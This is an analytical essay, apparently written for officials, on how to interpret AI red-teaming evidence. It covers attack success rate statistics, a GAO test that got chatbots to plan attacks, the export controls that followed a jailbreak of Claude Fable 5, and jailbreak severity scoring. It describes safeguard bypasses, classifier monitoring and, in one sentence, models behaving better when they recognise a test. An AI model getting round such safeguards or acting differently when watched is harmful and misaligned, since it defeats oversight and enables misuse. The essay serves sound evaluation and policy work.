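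To interpret a campaign against Heron, the official therefore needs to know how the same team does against other products. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model that testers already know can produce the harm. If the team can't get the harm out of that model, its failure against Heron proves little. The success rate against acceptable models is harder to estimate, because someone first has to establish that a model is acceptable. Evaluation awareness can also make the control misleading. If Heron behaves better when it recognises a test and the reference model doesn't, the control will overstate the team's ability to expose Heron.

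Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the clean-sheet bound goes back to a 1983 medical paper. Kaur also acknowledges that the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates, and that the success rates of the adaptive teams are invented to illustrate the formula. Kaur's employer, the security company APIsec, might benefit if developers commissioned more testing. This possible conflict of interest matters little for the formulas, which anyone can check, but the assumed rates matter a great deal, since changing one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes an adequate benchmark nearly worthless.

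### When two attack success rates are comparable

Officials often see attack success rates for two products, or for one product before and after a repair. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates can be compared only if they represent the same kind of quantity and the tests measure it accurately. Comparing different quantities would be like judging one medical treatment by how many patients survive two years and another by how many survive three.

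A published comparison of two jailbreaking methods reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. The method that scored 89 per cent had 392 attempts at each request, and the researchers scored the most promising response. The other method had one attempt. A method with only a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The comparison therefore didn't show which method was better.

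Chouldechova and colleagues also sent an older Llama model 160 requests without any jailbreak and collected 50 answers to each. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for the same model and requests with only one answer to each. That study's best jailbreak scored 88 per cent, also with many attempts, though a different judge scored the answers. Much of what looks like the effect of a clever attack may come from repeated attempts. An official who compares products should check that each was tested with the same number of attempts.

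The requests can also make the comparison meaningless. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules. A model that answered the other nine would get a bad score even though its answers might not break those rules.

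Even with the same requests and number of attempts, the judge can favour one product. The judge may be a person or another model, and it makes two kinds of mistake, missing harmful answers and flagging harmless ones. The expected score is

(share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose two products both give harmful answers half the time. For the first, the judge catches 76 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 per cent of the harmless ones, so it rates 46 per cent of all answers as harmful. For the second, it catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent, so it rates 60 per cent of all answers as harmful. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time in both cases, yet the second product looks more dangerous. A judge's error rates can differ between models in practice, and one research team found that its judges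 often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

False alarms matter even more when harm is rare. If 1 per cent of Heron's answers are harmful, and a judge catches 90 per cent of them but flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, Heron's score will be nearly 6 per cent. More than four in five of the flagged answers will be harmless. An official can reduce this problem by having specialists check every flagged answer and by asking for the judge's error rates on each product.

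Chance is still a problem when the measurements are accurate. Kaur calculates that if one product fails on 1 per cent of requests and another on 0.5 per cent, testers need about 3,700 requests for each product to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 520 requests each, the chance is about 23 per cent. A benchmark that is large enough to show that a product's failure rate is fairly low can therefore be too small to show that the product is safer than a rival.

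Chouldechova and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells AI systems and may not want customers to rank them by these scores. But their argument applies equally to rankings that favor Microsoft. They exempt red teaming that aims to find an example of a failure instead of measuring how often it happens, which can be valuable without a rate.

### The GAO covert test

GAO's covert test of four chatbots is useful mainly as evidence of this kind. The report (GAO-27-108814) came out on 18 November 2026. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO chose the four most-used platforms as of April. Its investigators used the versions that ordinary customers could get at the time, which were Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4, Grok 4 and models from the GPT-5 series. GAO labelled the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which companies' products helped plan the bombings and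 which helped plan the attacks on the electrical grid.

FedScoop reported that GAO ran one test on each platform and discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. By Kaur's method of counting, that makes four trials, however many prompts GAO used, and all four succeeded. If they are a fair sample of what skilled investigators could do to leading chatbots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 40 to 100 per cent.

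GAO called the plans "largely viable" after doing its own research, visiting sites and consulting experts. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that the experts included a bomb squad commander (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, 2026). However, *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the plans contained errors such as inaccurate maps, and that GAO did not test every instruction and changed some of its checks for safety reasons. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, but did not assess whether the attack would succeed.

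GAO's test results are strong evidence about access. One confirmed failure is enough to refute the claim that a product's safeguards reliably stop a determined user, and GAO found one on each platform. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). Walsh seems right that the companies do not fully control their products, at least for the versions GAO tested. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours per platform, but GAO cautioned, according to MeriTalk, that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

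Outsiders can't repeat the test because GAO withheld the prompts and methods. This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes the faults harder to fix. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. The investigators had chosen those prompts in reaction to an older model, so the retest doesn't count as 325 new trials. A fairer retest would give a new team the same goal and let it adapt its prompts to the new model.

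Some of the companies' safeguards acted late instead of failing outright. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors. A score based only on refusals leaves out late detection, which would not have kept the information from an attacker but could still help the police if the company reported the account in time.

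The test is very weak evidence about uplift. GAO's investigators should have ended up with viable plans whether chatbots make attacks much easier to plan or merely save a capable person some searching. The result is almost equally probable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the audit, said it showed the threat was "no longer theoretical". This is fair if she meant that public chatbots will give dangerous help, but GAO did not show that chatbots make a successful attack more likely.

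OpenAI raised the related problem that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and outside sources. This distinction mattered in RAND's biological planning trial. *Red-Teaming the Risks of Using AI in Biological Attacks* reports that the best-scoring plan came from a team of specialists in using language models. But when the organisers read the team's chat logs, they found that the plan relied on published academic research, not on the model's answers. Without the logs and the comparison teams that had only the internet, an observer might easily have credited the model.

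GAO accepted that a comparison with a control group would have value, but replied that its audit did not cover how much time chatbots might save. Cybernews nevertheless wrote that the chatbots had done in hours what would normally take weeks or months. This may be true, but GAO did not measure how long its investigators would have taken with a search engine.

A follow-up could measure the uplift with a randomised trial in which people plan on paper, with or without a chatbot. If 50% of those without a chatbot and 90% of those with one produced a viable plan, about 20 to 25 people in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference.

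## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5

GAO took about half a year to publish its findings after testing the four chatbots, but in June 2026 the US government acted on a much smaller red-team result in about a day. Amazon researchers had got past one safeguard on a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, and the Commerce Department put export controls on the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known time the US had used export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Both sides drew stronger conclusions from Amazon's finding than it supported.

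### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe monitors Fable's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made this screening overcautious, so it also blocks many requests that are probably harmless.

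By Thursday 11 June, Amazon's researchers had found a request that got the model to look for vulnerabilities, which its safeguards were meant to prevent. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Inside Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. That day Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did, but he also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's.

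Senior officials then tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the company now needed a licence to provide either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

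On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Documented facts and disputed claims

The government did not publish its order or reasons at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted. Many of the disputed claims come from unnamed sources. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describe the negotiations. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries Reuters' description of Lutnick's letter. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been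 jailbroken* (2026) relays a report about China.

| Question | Documented, or accepted by both sides | Asserted by one side |
|---|---|---|
| Did a safeguard fail? | Yes. Anthropic accepts that the classifiers normally block this behaviour | Officials: the failure was serious. Anthropic: it was a borderline case of routine defensive work |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It did not withdraw the models until the order came | David Sacks: its chief executive refused to fix the bypass |
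| How much time did it have? | The two sides spoke before the letter arrived | Officials: about 24 hours of persuasion. A source at Anthropic: 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| Could foreign spies get the models? | Lutnick's letter cited this risk | An unnamed person: officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic: the White House did not raise this in talks about the bypass |
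| Had the government approved Fable's release? | The law did not require its approval | A person close to Anthropic: yes |

On 13 June, Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his post in *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Sacks wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused". He said he believed this after conversations with people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand.

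Officials gave a more detailed account in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They said they had urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the vulnerabilities. Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable that day, but much weaker evidence that it declined to repair the model, since a company that didn't yet know what to repair would also ask for time and information.

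Anthropic announced its repair 18 days after the letter. If officials gave it 90 minutes, or even a full day, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, withdrawal was probably its only real option.

### The government's case

Sacks's main argument was that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities will get them. Anthropic had accepted much of this in its launch post, writing that the safeguards must withstand "sustained and sophisticated attempts" to bypass them because criminals would be motivated to try.

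Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 without safeguards show which capabilities its classifiers restricted access to. Opus 4.8 is a useful comparison because it was already on sale.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Find a flaw that crashes fully patched open-source software (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Progress through the stages of an attack on Chrome's code engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
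| Write a complete attack on a Firefox flaw, with some of the browser's protections removed | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models perform similarly on the easiest of these tasks and very differently on the last. An early version of Mythos 5 also completed AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts. No model has yet finished the attack on a newer range called Doing Life, which adds antivirus software and other basic defences but no active response. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model AISI had tested.

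If Fable's safeguards had failed generally, anyone with a subscription could have used these abilities. An official who heard about a bypass from Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic, two days after the release therefore had good reason to investigate quickly, even if the flaws in the demonstration were trivial. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* relays a claim that five other companies had also raised concerns. Their warnings would matter much more if they had found separate bypasses than if they had all heard about Amazon's.

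Officials also said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that they felt they had "proof", but did not say publicly what they had proof of. The NSA may only have confirmed that the request worked, which Anthropic does not dispute. It would be much more significant if the NSA had used the bypass to carry out attacks that aren't possible with other public models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When a congresswoman pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that this function belonged elsewhere in the department and mentioned CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He did not make clear whether CAISI had studied this particular bypass before Lutnick sent the letter. Kessler also confirmed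 that there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one for a letter of this kind.

The bypass also can't explain the whole order, because Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, and Mythos 5 went to its partners without the cyber safeguards that Amazon's researchers had got past. To justify restricting Mythos 5, officials needed a reason to think foreign agents would gain access to it, through those partners or otherwise. In April, outsiders had used information from a data breach to reach an earlier restricted version of Mythos. That precedent is a reason for concern about Anthropic's control of access, whether or not anyone had found a bypass in Fable.

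### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic mainly replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, the company wrote that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that recalling models for narrow bypasses like this one would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

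Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

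If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service gained almost nothing from the answers in Amazon's report, because it could have got them from a Chinese model that US export controls do not reach. The marginal harm demonstrated was therefore close to zero, and the report did not show that Fable was uniquely dangerous.

But a task that every model can do also can't show that the bypass was harmless. Fable would have found the simple flaws whether the technique gave full access to its hacking ability or access only to what Opus 4.8 can do. The result is about equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It did not let Sacks show that somebody had unlocked a cyberweapon or let Anthropic show that nobody could.

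The comparison tests have other limits. Anthropic wrote that the other models "could" find the flaws but didn't give the number of attempts or the success rates, so Fable might do on the first try what Haiku does on the twentieth. Anthropic also ran the tests itself. It reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but outsiders need the report's details to repeat the comparison.

A better experiment would apply the bypass to a task on which the models differ greatly, such as the Firefox test. Fable should succeed about 88 per cent of the time if the bypass unlocked its full ability, and about 9 per cent if it gave no more than Opus 4.8's ability. In ten independent attempts, five or more successes would be almost certain in the first case and have a probability below one in a thousand in the second. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber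 capabilities". An official should ask whether that statement is the result of such an experiment or only describes what was in Amazon's report.

Anthropic had some evidence that a harder task would have set off the safeguards. In the ExploitBench test, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. None of these attempts tried to evade the classifiers, so the result doesn't show whether they would catch the same task combined with a bypass. A failure on a minor request is still evidence that the classifiers have gaps, and a skilled attacker may be able to use one for more serious requests.

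### Moussouris, the open letter and Senator Warner

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's paper. She founded Luta Security, co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

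She reported that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The planted flaws matter because a model can't have memorised them, though they may have been easy to find. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) quotes her as saying that the paper discussed no new flaws in real code. The researchers had needed several manual steps to turn Fable's output into scripts for testing repairs.

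Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that finds flaws, repairs them and tests the repairs. She is right about the value of that work, but Anthropic accepts that its classifiers should have caught the request. By the company's own standard, a safeguard failed to block something Anthropic had chosen to block as a precaution. Her review is good evidence of what the paper contained, but weaker evidence of what the same technique could do on harder targets, which the paper apparently did not test.

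Anthropic chose her, and she had argued for years that export controls on hacking tools harm defenders. Neither fact refutes her technical description of the paper, which anyone with a copy could check. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn (2026) relays an unnamed source's claim that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", which is even less useful for judging whether her description was correct.

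On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking the federal government to lift the controls, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. About 100 security professionals had signed it by the next day. They wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could reproduce the reported results.

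Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed with her had not yet read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are not a hundred separate reviews of it. Their experience with other models is more relevant. It is consistent with Anthropic's scores for finding known flaws, where Opus 4.8 nearly matches Mythos 5. It is not consistent with the scores for writing attacks, where Mythos 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8 on Firefox. The signatories were therefore probably right about the flaws in Amazon's report, and wrong if they meant that Mythos has no special ability.

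Senator Mark Warner questioned the administration's motives in a statement to CyberScoop for *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He accepted that some models might need export restrictions, but pointed to the administration's "hostility toward Anthropic" and asked whether it was acting on objective security concerns "or something else". Warner is a Democrat, but he had taken the danger seriously enough to warn a Senate hearing about Mythos the day before the order.

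Some evidence supports his suspicion. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models, and an unnamed source told Axios that officials were bothered by a "lack of seriousness" in how the company had handled the release. Commerce also did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic and the letter's signatories agreed that it could find the same flaws. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Officials also had a legitimate reason to treat the two companies differently. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 34 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78 per cent for Mythos 5, so a successful bypass of GPT-5.5 would expose less capability.

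A hostile motive would be a reason to give less weight to claims that officials have not backed up in public, such as the NSA's "proof", but it would not make the bypass harmless.

### What thousands of hours of testing prove

Anthropic also said in its 12 June statement that, before Fable's release, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent "thousands of hours in total" attacking the safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop reported 1,000 hours. The number of independent campaigns matters more than the exact number of hours.

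If testers spent 3,000 hours and every campaign failed, the upper limit on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed depends heavily on how they divided the time:

| Hours per campaign | Number of campaigns | 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 63% |

Anthropic's statement doesn't give the number of campaigns. Longer campaigns are also more demanding tests, so three long campaigns that failed may be stronger evidence than the last row suggests. But even the most favourable row would not rule out a universal jailbreak after a public release. If each of 500 skilled attackers had an independent 1 per cent chance of finding one, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99 per cent. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one.

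The testing had also come closer to a universal jailbreak than Anthropic's summary suggests. Mowshowitz notes that the system card describes UK AISI as having demonstrated a substantial jailbreak and as saying it was making progress towards a universal one. He doubts that this prompted the order, since Anthropic would probably have reacted differently to news of a universal jailbreak. Still, an official should count partial progress by a capable team as evidence of weakness, even if the team has not found a universal method.

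Anthropic claimed the tests showed that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model. An official could learn much more from the same teams' results against those other models than from the total hours of testing.

Amazon found a narrow jailbreak, a kind of failure that Anthropic had said to expect and that the hours of testing could not rule out. The finding did not show that a universal jailbreak existed, so it is consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found one.

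### What changed before the controls ended

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that negotiations had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on security assessments, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. When he withdrew the controls four days later, he cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" suggests that the official reason was that the risk had fallen since 12 June, not that it had been overestimated.

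The most visible change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. According to Anthropic, it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the responses that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic did not publish how many tests it ran or how much the requests varied. If they were nearly identical, the figure shows only that Anthropic fixed one vulnerability.

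The new classifier probably does little to keep attackers from the specific information in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had listed among the models that could find the same flaws, so an attacker might get much the same answer from the older model. The classifier matters more if the bypass could have given attackers access to Fable's stronger abilities, but the published evidence doesn't settle whether it could.

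Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought well of the safeguards even before the repair. In that case, either the department did not have CAISI's opinion on 12 June, or it decided that something else mattered more.

Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them. It committed to telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, letting them test the fixes, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. It offered to help develop common voluntary standards, including a scale for rating how severe a jailbreak is.

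These promises made it more likely that Anthropic would tell officials about the next bypass before a competitor did, though they did not make Fable less capable. They also help explain why the government lifted the controls on Mythos 5. The new classifier can't explain that decision, because Mythos 5 runs with its cyber safeguards lifted. Mythos 5 came back before Fable, though only for approved organisations. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model and whether Anthropic would cooperate. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process under Executive Order 14409.

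Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If it wrongly flagged an additional 1 per cent of 10 million harmless requests a day, 100,000 more requests a day would go to a weaker model. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figure of 99 per cent is evidence against her first prediction, at least for this exact technique, but its admission about harmless requests supports the second. The company did not publish how many more harmless requests the classifier flags, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth it.

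## Grading the evidence and choosing a response

When officials restricted Fable 5, they did not publish estimates of how likely the danger was or how much harm a mistaken shutdown would do. Anyone who has interpreted the tests of Heron needs at least rough estimates of both before choosing a response.

### What each mistake costs

An official can release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and these mistakes are seldom equally bad. Kaur calls the ratio of their harms the loss ratio, *L*. If releasing an unsafe Heron would do a hundred times as much harm as delaying a safe one, *L* is 100.

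The official should release Heron if the expected cost of release is no greater than the expected cost of delay:

P(unsafe) × cost of an unsafe release ≤ P(safe) × cost of a needless delay

This is the same as requiring the odds that Heron is unsafe to be at most 1/*L*. A test result multiplies the earlier odds, *O*, by its likelihood ratio, so a clean result is good enough only if its likelihood ratio is at most 1/(*L* × *O*).

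With *L* = 100 and even odds, the ratio has to be 0.01 or lower, which would reduce the probability that Heron is unsafe from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1 request in 100, and an acceptable model to half as many. Heron would then need to handle 915 independent requests without giving a harmful answer. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 1,000, Heron would need 9,204, and at 1 in 10,000 it would need 92,097. A laboratory can easily send 915 requests, but the other two totals are larger than every test set Kaur examined.

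An official may reasonably reject these numbers, since the failure rates are assumptions and the cost of a catastrophe that hasn't happened is partly a guess. But stating the numbers shows which disagreements matter. If a colleague thinks *L* should be 1,000 instead of 100, the test at the 1-in-100 rate grows only from 915 requests to about 1,370. If the colleague thinks unsafe models fail a tenth as often, the test becomes ten times as long, so the two should spend their time discussing the failure rate.

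Stating the numbers can also reveal that an official doesn't believe them. If the odds that Heron is unsafe are 1 to 200 and *L* is 100, an official following the rule would release Heron without any test. An official who finds that reckless must think the odds or the loss ratio is higher. At the other extreme, if an official demands a ratio of 0.01 when the unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000, the test would require about 921,000 clean requests. In practice, that means refusing to release the model on this kind of evidence.

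### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The rule above sorts models into safe and unsafe, but officials often have to judge a single bypass, which may be trivial or very serious. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on 30 June 2026, it pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Within days Anthropic published a fuller version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. At the end of November it still called the scale an "early draft". The four criteria are:

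- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts. The score is lower if an expert has to pick out the few answers that work.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target, task or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores 0.
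- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, can score 0.

The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scorer stops there and rates the finding CJS-0. Scorers may raise the calculated level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

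Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes some of the company's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0. Another example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, made public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else could have helped attackers greatly, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it.

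Heron's universal jailbreak can serve as a test case, with a few more invented details:

| Criterion | Finding | Rough score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Heron completes 77 of the 100 exercises; the best free model completes 58 | Middling |
| Breadth | The technique works on nearly any request about intrusion | High |
| Ease of weaponization | It usually works on the first or second try | High |
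| Discoverability | A specialist needed two months to find it and told only Heron's maker | Zero |

The jailbreak would probably rate medium or high, near the middle of the scale. Posting the technique online would raise its discoverability score from zero to the maximum. If somebody released a free model as good as Heron, the capability gain would fall to zero and the finding would become CJS-0, however broad and easy the technique was. The scale therefore applies a marginal standard, and a series of small gains could escape it just as they can escape a marginal threshold.

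A scorer also can't count gains that nobody has tested. Based on Anthropic's comparison tests, Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would probably score zero for capability gain, and that would end the scoring. An official should accept a zero only if the testers also tried the jailbreak on tasks that weaker models can't do.

### What CVSS can teach

Software companies already have a common score for flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cites as an example of an agreed standard. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* defines a score from 0 to 10. Its Base measures describe what is constant about a flaw, its Threat measures describe what changes over time, and its Environmental measures describe what is particular to one user's systems. Scoring a flaw on the Base measures alone means assuming the worst about threat and environment.

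CJS handles change over time better than a Base score because scorers compare the jailbreak with the tools available at the time. But CJS has no equivalent of the environmental measures. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

The history of CVSS is also a warning against tying government action directly to a score. Research cited by Resilient Cyber found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. In June 2026, two days before the controls on Fable, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set the urgency of repairs by four other factors: whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage they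 can do afterwards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, the security executive Denis Calderone agreed that CVSS alone is an unreliable guide, but asked who would make sure agencies assess the risk instead of ticking a box.

An official can ask much the same about a jailbreak: whether the public can reach the model, whether anyone has used the technique in a real attack, whether one person can run it against hundreds of targets, and what a success gives the attacker. Actual use isn't one of the four CJS criteria, so a score may leave out the most worrying fact about a jailbreak. But Anthropic has promised to begin deploying fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

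### Who should do the scoring

Developers are drafting the scale for judging their own products, and they also do most of the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, note that developers grade the jailbreaks researchers report to them, often by rules the researchers can't see. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to give those jailbreaks low grades.

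Secrecy makes this harder to detect. Researchers who join OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty programmes for biological and chemical jailbreaks must sign agreements not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's programme for Fable's cyber jailbreaks requires no such agreement, and anyone can report to it and publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Under CJS, secrecy can also lower the score, because a confidential technique counts as hard to discover. That is reasonable when a specialist has just reported the technique, but others may find it independently.

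Barton-Cooper and Gleave still support CJS, and they are probably right to. A developer has less room to play down a finding when outsiders know the criteria and the calculated level is a minimum. But the developer can still argue that existing tools do the same job, which would reduce the capability gain to zero and end the scoring. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the case would appear in published statistics. Later, an outside clearinghouse would do the grading and coordinate repairs, much as a centre at Carnegie Mellon University has done for software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he has relevant experience and possibly an interest in more outside testing.

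Resilient Cyber would rather move the scale to a body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI flaws. The scoring project's founding members include Resilient Cyber's author and people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

Developers have a good case for helping to write the criteria, because they see more attacks on their models than anyone else, but a much weaker case for deciding the final score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. CAISI could score each serious jailbreak on the same four criteria, using its own tests, and explain where it disagrees with the developer, so officials don't need to wait for a new institution.

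### What belongs in the evidence file

A severity level or benchmark score is of little use to reviewers who can't see how someone arrived at it. Officials should keep a short file on every result they rely on. The table shows what the file on Heron's hacking ability might contain, with some further invented results.

| Entry | Heron's file |
|---|---|
| Claim | An attacker who can fail unnoticed could use Heron to complete most tasks like the laboratory's |
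| Threshold | 60 of 100 exercises, announced before the test; number of attempts not stated |
| Conditions | Named version; refusals off; 50 million tokens per attempt; no credit for answers found online |
| Trial count | 100 exercises, up to five attempts at each; 77 completed |
| Baseline | The best free model, under the same conditions, completed 58 |
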